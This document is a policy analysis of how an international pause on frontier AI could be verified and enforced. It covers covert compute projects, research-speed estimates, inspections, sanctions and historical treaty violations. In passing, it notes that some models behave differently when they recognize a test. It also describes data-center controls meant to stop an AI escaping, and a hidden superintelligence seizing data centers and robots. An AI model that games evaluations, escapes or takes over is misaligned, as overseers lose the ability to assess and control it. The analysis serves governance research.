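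Lower reporting limits would help little, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small. Inside a declared company, inspectors could look for the pattern across hundreds of experiments. If the researchers worked separately on private machines, their only link might be the messages they send to share results. An informant or an intelligence agency might find those messages, but chip monitoring would not.

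Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research in later training runs. Scher proposes that they review the code of large training runs on monitored chips and reject any run that uses methods unknown before the agreement. Small improvements help most in large runs, and most large clusters would be monitored, so violators would need a large hidden cluster to benefit fully. The review would also catch improvements from experiments that inspectors had missed. But it can't stop a covert project from using published or stolen methods on its own chips, and better data filtering may leave little trace in the training code.

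Testing finished models can also help detect violations. If a company's models keep improving when its compute and methods are supposed to stay fixed, the company has probably changed something. This evidence is only suggestive, because researchers can't accurately predict capability from compute and data, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Secrecy, privacy and scientific freedom

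More thorough checks usually reveal more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI verification with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement might similarly leave out small experiments and research. AI tools could make the trade-off worse, because software that finds more violations in a company's records can also extract more of its secrets.

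AI Frontiers gives less weight to secrecy because, it argues, the United States and China can already steal much of what inspectors would see. That may be true of research ideas, which employees take with them when they change companies. But a company that expects some theft may still object to giving a rival's government permanent access, and inspectors might also see military or intelligence work running on the same systems.

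Rules about chips intrude much less on ordinary people than rules about research do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's registration and inspection duties with the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax, and guesses that these duties would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is reasonable for factories and data centers, but not for software that records activity on a researcher's work computer or for officials who read papers before publication. US law already allows secrecy orders on inventions that affect national security, but computer scientists are used to sharing code openly. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

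The proposed safeguards mostly limit what inspectors see and what any one government can do. Automated reviewers could report only suspected violations, and humans would look at the underlying material only when necessary. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve search warrants, and a researcher's own government could supervise interviews. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could shut down another's chips. For research that requires training AI models, the hardwired pause would allow internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent projects.

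Baker and colleagues also want monitoring to cover only large-scale computing, which would leave most universities and hobbyists alone. This conflicts with strict limits on research because small experiments would be exempt. An agreement could allow some algorithmic progress and restrict compute more tightly to compensate, or it could require monitoring of many more researchers and their machines.

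## How fast a hidden project could advance

Inspectors would probably miss some chips and some research, and the damage would depend on how quickly a covert project could use them to build better AI. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with half a million hidden chips in 2029 would need about 14 years to make the progress that the AI industry would make in one year without a pause. Leaked methods, stolen models or a late start to the agreement could shorten that to a few years.

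A project's speed depends on its chips, which limit how many experiments it can run and how large a model it can train, and on the people who choose the experiments and interpret the results. It also depends on the models the project starts with, how much of the research those models can do, and the knowledge that reaches it from outside. Secrecy limits chips and staff the most, but a stolen model or a published method speeds up the work without more of either.

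### Half a percent of the compute

In the branch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about 0.5 percent as much compute as the open effort uses for research.

To turn that share into a speed, suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power α. The covert project then runs at 0.005^α times the speed of the open effort. If α is 0.5, as Gan assumes, it runs at 7 percent of the open effort's speed. The table shows how many times slower than the open effort a covert project would be for several values of α and three sizes of hidden stock.

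| Power α | 100,000 hidden chips | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 41 | 19 |

Nobody has measured α for a project this small, and it affects the project's speed more than the number of chips does. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3 makes the 500,000-chip project about eight times as fast, while tripling its chips makes it at most about twice as fast. A high α is plausible if researchers can only confirm good ideas in large experiments. It could be near 0.1 if the next big advance is an idea that a few people can test on a few chips, as some critics of Plan A expect.

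The comparison is with an unrestricted open effort, but an agreement would also slow permitted work. Plan A stretches the last year before superintelligence to eleven years, so permitted work averages about 9 percent of normal speed. The covert project is slightly slower than permitted work if α is 0.5, and more than twice as fast if α is 0.3. In the faster case, a covert project that started level with the permitted frontier would reach superintelligence in about 2034, six years before the plan intends anyone to.

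One reader took the scenario to mean that the covert project would succeed in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year's work. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little. The square-root rule gives almost the same date, 2043, which is 14 years after 2029. This match isn't independent confirmation, since the group's own model has more parts than this formula.

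The project could be slower than the table suggests for several reasons. One is that, without an agreement, the open effort's compute would have kept growing. If it grew 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's chip stock recently has, the project's share would fall to 0.15 percent, and under the square-root rule it would be 26 times slower instead of 14.

The project also has to train its models. Half a million chips is a lot today, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on something over 100,000. But if training runs keep growing 4 to 5 times a year, a frontier run in early 2029 will take 25 to 40 times as much computing as Astra's. Even if the project's chips were as fast as Astra's, it would need all of them for about two to four years to complete one such run.

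Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter on the scenario believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use, though MIRI knows of no good estimates. If half of the project's chips failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, the 14 years would become more than 50 under the square-root rule.

The formula also leaves out technical staff. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000. If a covert project employed 50 researchers of similar quality, its speed would fall from 7 percent of the open pace to about 2 percent. This assumes that staff count for half as much as compute, roughly in line with their share of development costs.

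Automated researchers could remove that limit. If each copy of a capable model needed eight chips, a tenth of the project's chips could run about 6,000 copies at once, and the project would not have to recruit more people or keep them quiet. But this would help only if the project had a model good enough to do the research.

### Leaked methods

China's AI companies show how much outside knowledge might matter. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's stock. Yet Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, and Scher and colleagues put the lag at about six months. If China's companies could draw only on their own research and the square-root rule held, they would progress at about a third of the leaders' speed and fall another eight months behind every year.

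This has two likely explanations. Compute may matter less than the square-root rule implies, and a covert project would then be faster than 7 percent even without help. Or Chinese companies may make up the difference by learning from published methods and other companies' models, in which case the project's speed would depend on how much it could still learn during a pause. The comparison is also rough, because American companies compete with one another and repeat much of the same research, so the leaders don't get the full benefit of their country's compute.

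RAND, a US research organization, warns that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could compress years of AI progress. Such leaks could speed up a slow project considerably. Suppose permitted research on algorithms continues at a tenth of its normal speed, and all of it reaches a covert project that is doing its own research at 7 percent of that normal speed. If the two don't overlap, the project's algorithms improve at 17 percent of normal speed. That is about 6 times slower than the open effort would have been, rather than 14 times slower. To get the same gain from hardware instead, the project would need nearly six times as many chips.

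| Speed of permitted algorithm research | Covert project if half of it leaks | Covert project if all of it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 times slower | 14 times slower |
| A tenth of normal | 8 times slower | 6 times slower |
| Half of normal | 3 times slower | 1.8 times slower |

The bottom row shows why an agreement that limits only chips could speed up a covert project. If thousands of researchers keep publishing at half their old pace, the project gains far more from their research than from its own.

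Plan A restricts algorithms for this reason, but it also requires companies to publish their research. It predicts that publication will discourage companies from investing in algorithms, because competitors could use any discovery immediately. An interviewer countered that freedom to publish attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. One of Plan A's writers found this compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. If the regulation fails, any covert project will be able to use the new methods as soon as they are published.

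Some methods are less useful to a covert project than others. A new network design or training formula fits in a short paper, but a huge library of training exercises or software closely fitted to a particular chip is much harder to pass on. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most efficiency gains depend on scale, many published improvements would also be less useful to a project limited to small training runs. The "all of it leaks" column is therefore an upper limit.

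### Stolen models

Stealing a model gives a hidden project a more advanced starting point. A project that begins six months of normal progress behind the frontier and runs at 7 percent of normal speed needs seven years to catch up. If it copies the best model's weights, it catches up in a day. It also gains a better automated researcher and can train its own models on the stolen model's output.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) covered an investigation into how well American AI companies protect their models. Researchers told the investigators that security had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". OpenAI said the claims about it appeared outdated. If the investigators were right, planners should assume that a determined state could have a copy of any model that existed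 before the agreement.

An agreement could make later thefts harder. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also obstruct a thief. They matter more as the pause goes on, because the permitted frontier keeps rising and each successful theft would let the covert project catch up again.

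A state may not need to steal anything to start a covert project. The agreements let existing systems stay in use, so both governments would begin with the models their own companies had built. If companies that were behind could keep working up to the agreed limit, a covert project in their country could start from that limit too.

### Agreements that start late

Plan A describes covert projects as a greater concern if a deal begins once AI is automating much of its own development. One of its authors thinks a deal's prospects are very good if it starts a year before AI can take over the coding at AI companies, and better still if it starts earlier.

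A covert project would finish sooner if the deal began later, mainly because less work would remain. A project that is 14 times slower than the open effort needs 14 years if superintelligence is a year away when the deal begins, but only three and a half if it is three months away. Nine months of delay in the negotiations would therefore shorten the covert project by more than ten years. If methods also leaked from permitted research at a tenth of normal speed, the project would need only about a year and a half in the three-month case. Inspectors would also have much less time to find it.

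A late deal also helps a covert project because the models it starts with can do much of the research. The project then needs chips and a copy of a model that can do this work, whereas under an early deal it would have to find skilled people who will keep a secret.

Its shortage of chips might slow it more at that stage, though. When AI does the research, developers need compute to run the researchers as well as the experiments, so α is probably higher. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a project three months of normal progress away from superintelligence would need about ten years to get there instead of three and a half. That is still less than the 14 years it would need if the deal began a year before superintelligence and α were 0.5. How far α would rise is unknown, and hoping for a large increase would be a poor reason to delay an agreement.

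### MIRI's argument that covert projects would be too small

MIRI expects some cheating under its draft agreement but doubts that a covert project in a member state could get far. Its argument has five premises:

1. Governments that fear extinction will accept intrusive inspections.
2. Inspectors will then find most existing chips and practically all new ones, leaving somewhere between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents hidden.
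3. The hidden stock will shrink as chips fail and the search continues.
4. Few people are critical to frontier research, so governments can make sure those people aren't working on a covert project.
5. The chips and research that escape control will be too little for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

The first premise depends on governments fearing superintelligence, and MIRI accepts that they don't today. One commenter on Plan A doubts that fear would be enough even if they did. He thinks each country can gain power by building AI stronger than the level that is best for both. If leaders think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit but still have a reason to exceed it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. That may be true, but MIRI makes a different claim, that leaders will be too frightened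 of superintelligence to let anyone build it.

The numbers in the second premise are one MIRI writer's guess, and the low and high ends imply very different speeds. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips today. If half of them are used for research, as Plan A assumes for 2029, then 10,000 hidden chips would be 0.1 percent of the research total and 500,000 would be 5 percent. Under the square-root rule, the smaller project would be 32 times slower than the open effort and the larger one 4.5 times slower.

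Under an early agreement, the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share of the world's compute, which is a drawback, but the hidden project would also have more work left to do. If superintelligence were four years away, even the 500,000-chip project would need about 18 years, compared with 14 for a project of that size in Plan A.

MIRI supports its fourth premise with another gut estimate, that progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps 33 percent of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Watching 500 people is manageable, and a covert project that recruited many of them would risk attracting attention. MIRI would also place government auditors inside former AI developers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But a third of the present rate is still fast compared with the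 speeds in this section, so governments would have to control far more than 500 people to stop algorithms from improving.

Limits on chips would not fill that gap. MIRI estimates from early research that its chip controls would block only about a third of algorithmic innovations. The fourth premise also weakens as AI takes over research, which is one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

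The last premise doesn't follow from the other four without an estimate of how fast the remaining chips and people could work, which MIRI doesn't give. MIRI says only that the number of unmonitored chips would likely be low enough not to be a major concern, and that this is hard to predict. The low end of the range given by the formula above supports MIRI's conclusion, but at the high end the conclusion depends on keeping new methods away from the project and starting the agreement early.

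A reader asked MIRI whether Latin American drug cartels could run a hidden project, since they have money and an interest in unusual weapons, and might hire researchers who had lost their careers to a ban. MIRI called this a real problem but expected governments to deny cartels both chips and expertise, as they try to do with weapons of mass destruction. MIRI's proposed agreement would also leave a large legal market for AI chips, so owners would not have useless chips to sell. A cartel would probably advance more slowly than a state, because it would have to buy on the black market what a government could divert from its own companies.

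A coalition that stopped all frontier research might also lose track of what a covert project could achieve. MIRI discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a cheater has. The project could show whether α is closer to 0.3 or 0.7, which nobody can work out from theory. But it might also produce the dangerous system that the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea.

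### The chance that a covert project wins

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the covert project in its scenario wins at less than 10 percent, and concludes that starting one would not be worthwhile. The chance can be this low even if neither detection nor slowness is certain, because the project has to both stay hidden and advance fast enough. With a hypothetical 30 percent chance of staying hidden and, if it did, a 30 percent chance of being fast enough, it would win 9 percent of the time.

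Rodriguez and Cox summarize the plan's position as the claim that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with transparent projects. Under the formula, that is true for 500,000 chips and no outside help if α is above about 0.45. For 1.5 million chips, which a reader quoted as the median, α has to be above 0.57, so the square-root rule (α = 0.5) would make the covert project slightly faster than the transparent projects.

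Astral Codex Ten reports a longer estimate: a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Such a project would have 3 million chips in 2029 and, under the square-root rule, would take about six years to make the last year of progress. The formula gives a decade if α is about 0.66. Worn-out chips and a small staff could also explain the difference, but the estimate leaves less room for error than it seems to.

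Plan A argues that a small covert project would be more dangerous in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. One of its writers imagines a project with 100,000 chips that improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 during the 2030s. By 2040 the project is a few years from fully automating AI research, while everyone else has made no progress. He argues that a project of that size would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the rest of the world would have powerful AI too.

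That illustration assumes a fast project. At the usual threefold yearly gain, a factor of 10 to 100 is about two to four years of normal progress in algorithms, so the project would advance at 20 to 40 percent of normal speed. The square-root rule gives 3 percent for 100,000 chips. He says it isn't obvious how such a situation would turn out.

The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry thinks Plan A is more vulnerable than his proposal. A hidden superintelligence in a world with few computers or robots would have to build factories before it could do much, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, the same system could try to take over large data centers, robots and drones that already exist. He accepts that this defense fails if a superintelligence could build decisive weapons in a basement. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a covert project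 could do after it succeeded, and estimating research speed can't resolve that.

### Gaining from a rival's slowdown

The AI Futures Project's 10 percent estimate is the chance that a covert Chinese project succeeds. A reader of its work thought a covert project was much more likely than that, because signing the deal would slow the United States, which might make cheating worthwhile for China even if its project never won. He was describing the chance that China starts a project, so both could be right. An agency should then expect covert projects that will probably fail.

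China would get the American slowdown even if it signed and complied, so the objection is also wrong to count that slowdown as a benefit of cheating. Friedman argues that Plan A already gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. If so, China would risk losing a good deal by running a covert project, since inspectors might find it and the United States might go back to racing. Friedman concludes, however, that these terms would be unacceptable in Washington, which would make the deal less likely.

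A covert project could still be useful to a government as insurance. After ten years at 7 percent of normal speed, it would have made about eight months of normal progress. If the deal then collapsed, the government could use any methods its rivals lacked in its large, declared data centers. The leading AI developers are often only a few months apart, so that could be reason enough to run a project that had almost no chance of winning while the deal held.

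## Enforcement against violators and countries outside the agreement

After a covert project is discovered, governments still have to confirm what it is, establish who is behind it and make them stop. They could often do this when the violator is a company, and sometimes when it is a state without nuclear weapons. If the violator is the United States or China, other countries could impose sanctions or restart their own AI development, but they would be very unlikely to bomb its data centers.

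Arms control officials made a similar distinction during the Cold War. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was then being negotiated. The assessment distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Even if an agency collected the information perfectly, a violator could still end up better off than if it had complied.

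Detection matters least when a country breaks the agreement openly. If China expelled the inspectors from its declared data centers, everyone would know within hours. But under the square-root rule, China's existing chips would still let it make a year of normal progress in a little over three years. If superintelligence were three months of normal progress away, other governments would have about nine months to respond.

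### From the first signal to a response

Suppose American analysts notice in images that a Chinese paper mill has far more cooling equipment than it needs. Intelligence agencies would first compare the images with other evidence, which could take weeks or months. They might also hesitate to share what they know if doing so would expose an informant.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States could then ask China for an explanation. China would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer was unconvincing, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours. Foreign officials could watch the mill in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have to approve the inspectors.

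Scher and colleagues limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country. Four rounds a year of the satellite search described earlier would produce about forty false alarms. If they were all in one country, inspectors could visit only half the sites.

Finding chips in the mill would not settle who was responsible. Beijing could blame a company or a local official, and the operators might have wiped the machines. The Council would have to decide whether China had broken the agreement, and governments would then have to agree on a response.

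The draft's deadlines add up to about six days, but it sets none for evaluating the signal, approving the inspection, ruling on the violation or acting on the ruling. Suppose evaluation took two months, approval one, the ruling one and action three, for a total of seven months. In Gan's main scenario, a violator would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started one year into the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. A seven-month response would therefore be too late for a violation that started two years into the pause, even if the signal came on the day the cheating began.

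A slow response to a violation does less harm when the covert project is small. A project running at 7 percent of normal speed makes about as much progress in seven months as it would in two weeks at full speed. Governments need to respond fastest to a violator that has many chips or is already close to superintelligence.

The biggest obstacle is that the Council's decisions must be unanimous, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own territory and rulings against themselves. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the same weakness in nuclear enforcement, where countries with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by letting any member act on credible evidence without the Council's approval, but each government must then decide alone whether to confront a great power.

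### What an agency can do itself

At declared sites, the draft's Coalition Technical Body could refuse permission for a training run, order a pause in one that looked dangerous, or require owners to switch off chips that it couldn't monitor. It could also tighten the limits on training for thirty days before the Council had to approve the change.

These powers depend on the host government's cooperation. The body would have no police, army or intelligence service of its own, so it would rely on member states to find secret projects and punish violators. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but governments decide on penalties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules because they combine legal duties with inspections.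 But inspectors under either treaty cannot enter a country that refuses them.

Only states can arrest people, freeze assets, stop shipments or attack a facility. They can act quickly against companies in their own territory. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A government will not use these powers against its own covert project.

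### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

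A state that takes Protective Actions must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use them to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The legal basis for these attacks is disputable. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. The promise not to retaliate matters most from the country under attack, but that country's promise is also the least reliable because it has probably already broken the agreement.

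The table gives a rough judgment, based partly on the cases discussed below, of whether members would use each measure against the United States or China.

| Measure | Likely use against the United States or China | Main escalation risk |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring or removal of chips | Only if the violator agrees | Low |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Likely, but limited by the cost to members' own trade | Trade retaliation, including cuts in chips or minerals |
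| Cyber sabotage | Plausible if the attacker can deny it | Attacks on other computer systems, or a belief that war is starting |
| Seizure of chips | Plausible in a third country, unlikely on the violator's territory | An armed clash |
| Strikes on data centers | Very unlikely | War between nuclear powers |

The United States has been slow to confront a nuclear-armed violator before. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and left the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations in order to protect negotiations. The five-year gap fits that view, though American officials also spent those years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

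Governments do sanction nuclear powers, as Western countries have sanctioned Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The sanctions did not end the war. A year after the invasion, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. North Korea continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

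Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents for military action, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons don't rule out attacks, since India and Pakistan both have them and struck each other's territory in May 2025. But neither was trying to destroy a program that the other considered essential to its survival.

Data centers are easy to damage. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune (2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Under the MIRI draft, monitored data centers would also serve ordinary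 customers, so a strike to stop a forbidden training run could cut off hospitals and banks.

### Making the threat credible without starting a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring a race by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. States would agree in advance on the order of escalation, from espionage to covert sabotage to possible military strikes, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They could begin by corrupting a model's weights or training data, which would endanger fewer people than bombing a building.

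*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that such a threat works only if the people involved share some basic beliefs about AI, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". It acknowledges that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and doesn't determine which risk is greater. A threat that works only if everyone interprets it correctly is an unreliable way to enforce a pause for decades.

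Military threats also depend on being able to reach the target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, suggests that countries could agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban would make secret projects easier to find, but governments might refuse it because it would also make declared projects easier to attack.

Scher and colleagues mention some technical alternatives to an attack. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers, or build chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses. Delays would then hurt the violator, because a license would expire while governments were still arguing. However, a covert project would try to use chips made before the agreement, which would lack these locks. A government might also fear that its rival would switch off its chips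 during an unrelated crisis.

### Three violations of earlier treaties

The history of other treaties shows how long violations can last.

| Violation | When it began | Public warning | Confirmation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 production in China | About 2012 | May 2018 | May 2019 | China closed illegal producers in 2018 and 2019 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Before the treaty took effect in 1975 | US accusation in March 1980 | A scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the program in 1992 | Diplomatic pressure, without formal treaty penalties |
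| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2001 | August 2002 | IAEA visit in February 2003 | First UN sanctions in December 2006 |

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to end almost all production by 2010. Scientists became suspicious when the amount in the atmosphere fell more slowly than expected. Environmental investigators found Chinese foam factories using the gas, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. By 2019, about a year after the problem became public, global emissions had dropped close to their earlier level.

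The response was quick partly because the Chinese government had little reason to protect the producers. A government that wanted the pause would likewise have little reason to protect a private company hiding AI chips. The same detection method wouldn't work, though, because AI training releases no gas that sensors in another country could measure.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel to a covert AI project run by a great power. It employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes with a civilian cover. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Members could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The program continued for more than a decade after the leak.

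An AI agreement with routine inspections would improve on that treaty, but it might still depend on defectors to find a well-hidden site. The Soviet program also shows that a large secret won't necessarily leak quickly. It had a large staff, but many of them worked on small parts of the program and had little contact with the outside world.

Governments took more than four years to impose UN sanctions on Iran after learning of its violation at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant, and IAEA inspectors found centrifuges there six months later. The IAEA's board did not formally declare Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005. Iran did suspend enrichment for part of that time while it negotiated with European governments.

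A cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, later destroyed many of the centrifuges. Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, almost 23 years after the public learned about Natanz. Attacks on a nuclear program can delay it because the country has to rebuild equipment and produce more material. An attack on a data center might cause less delay, since copies of the model could survive.

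### Transparency as a security risk

A government may refuse inspections even if it plans to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side, but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information used to verify compliance can also expose other military capabilities or targets.

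For AI, a full declaration would give a rival the location, power supply and capacity of every large data center. That information would make enforcement more credible because states would know what to attack, but it would also be useful in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. The country with weaker defenses would have more to fear from declaring, even if both disclosed the same information.

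Inspectors have sometimes found ways to learn only what they need. Under the INF Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they used a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. The paper also finds that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A pause needs a narrower test of whether a site is training a forbidden model, but that test isn't ready either.

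The MIRI draft would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. That would protect military secrets, but it would also give countries a reason to label suspicious data centers as sensitive. AI's many civilian uses add to the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to limit a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses.

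Coe and Vaynman's argument explains why intrusive agreements are rare, but such agreements are still possible. In a later book, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to accept them. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Supporters of a pause can prepare for such an opportunity, but it may not come before AI becomes dangerous.

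### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members, and could also stop non-members from renting chips online or using members' AI models.

An embargo would be powerful against a country without its own chip industry. Suppose a non-member had 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of today's world stock. If half the world's stock is used for research, the non-member would have 2 percent as much compute as today's entire research effort. Under the square-root rule, it would progress about seven times more slowly than the world does now. If it could expand its stock 3.3-fold each year, it would match today's research compute in a little over three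 years. An embargo would prevent that growth, and if half the country's chips failed within five years, it would progress ten times more slowly than the world does now.

The embargo would need the cooperation of the countries that dominate chip production, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the agency.

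The same pressure would work less well on China if China left the agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the US tightening export controls, and concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". That conclusion is too strong for AI, because China's share of the world's AI chips is still small, even though its companies have stayed close to the frontier.

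A country could also join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The draft therefore treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, because chips usually last only a few years and a factory can keep producing new ones. A departing member would have to hand over or disable both its machines and its chips during its notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

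### Companies and researchers who leave

Companies can't easily move a data center full of chips, but they can open an office abroad and rent computing power online. Under the MIRI draft, each member would be responsible for any part of a project that takes place on its territory. If a company in one member country hired a researcher in another to run chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work within their borders. A company could escape the rules only by moving everything outside the coalition, where an embargo would limit the chips available.

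Researchers can move to countries outside the agreement and take valuable knowledge with them. US export law already requires a license to share certain technologies with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Governments could extend such rules to AI research, but they would struggle to stop a researcher from explaining an idea after moving abroad. Banning researchers from emigrating would be more effective but much harder to justify in a democracy.

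Paying researchers to do other work would be less repressive. In 1994, the United States and other governments set up a center that helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. A similar program for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies would cost $5 billion a year at $1 million per person. The same money would buy about 160,000 H100 chips at the price Scher and colleagues give, fewer chips than Google's Omaha site holds. Some researchers would still leave because they opposed the pause or wanted to be the first to build superintelligence.

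### Two objections from 2023

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably never become global, because each country could gain so much by refusing to join or by cheating. Without a global pause, she expected research and the least cautious researchers to move to countries with weaker rules. She also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent tyranny more likely.

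Chip production is concentrated, so researchers who relocated could be cut off from chips and would make slow progress without them. This weakens part of her argument about relocation. Her doubt about global participation remains strong, because the United States and China have not agreed to limit training.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that strong enforcement powers may be unnecessary. Once leaders understand that a race to superintelligence would endanger everyone and probably cause a conflict, fear of that conflict may be enough to keep them in the agreement. This argument assumes that leaders act rationally and agree about the danger. Scher and colleagues consider the threat of force essential because some leaders may see superintelligence as beneficial.

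Scher and colleagues also argue that continuing without an agreement carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon and think people could control it. The Technical Body in their draft seems unlikely to become a world government, since it has no army and two countries can veto its decisions. A more likely abuse is that member governments use their new powers to watch researchers and critics at home.

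Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, warned in 2023 that a temporary pause could become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One of his examples is Germany, where a three-month halt to some nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Governments might extend an AI pause in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

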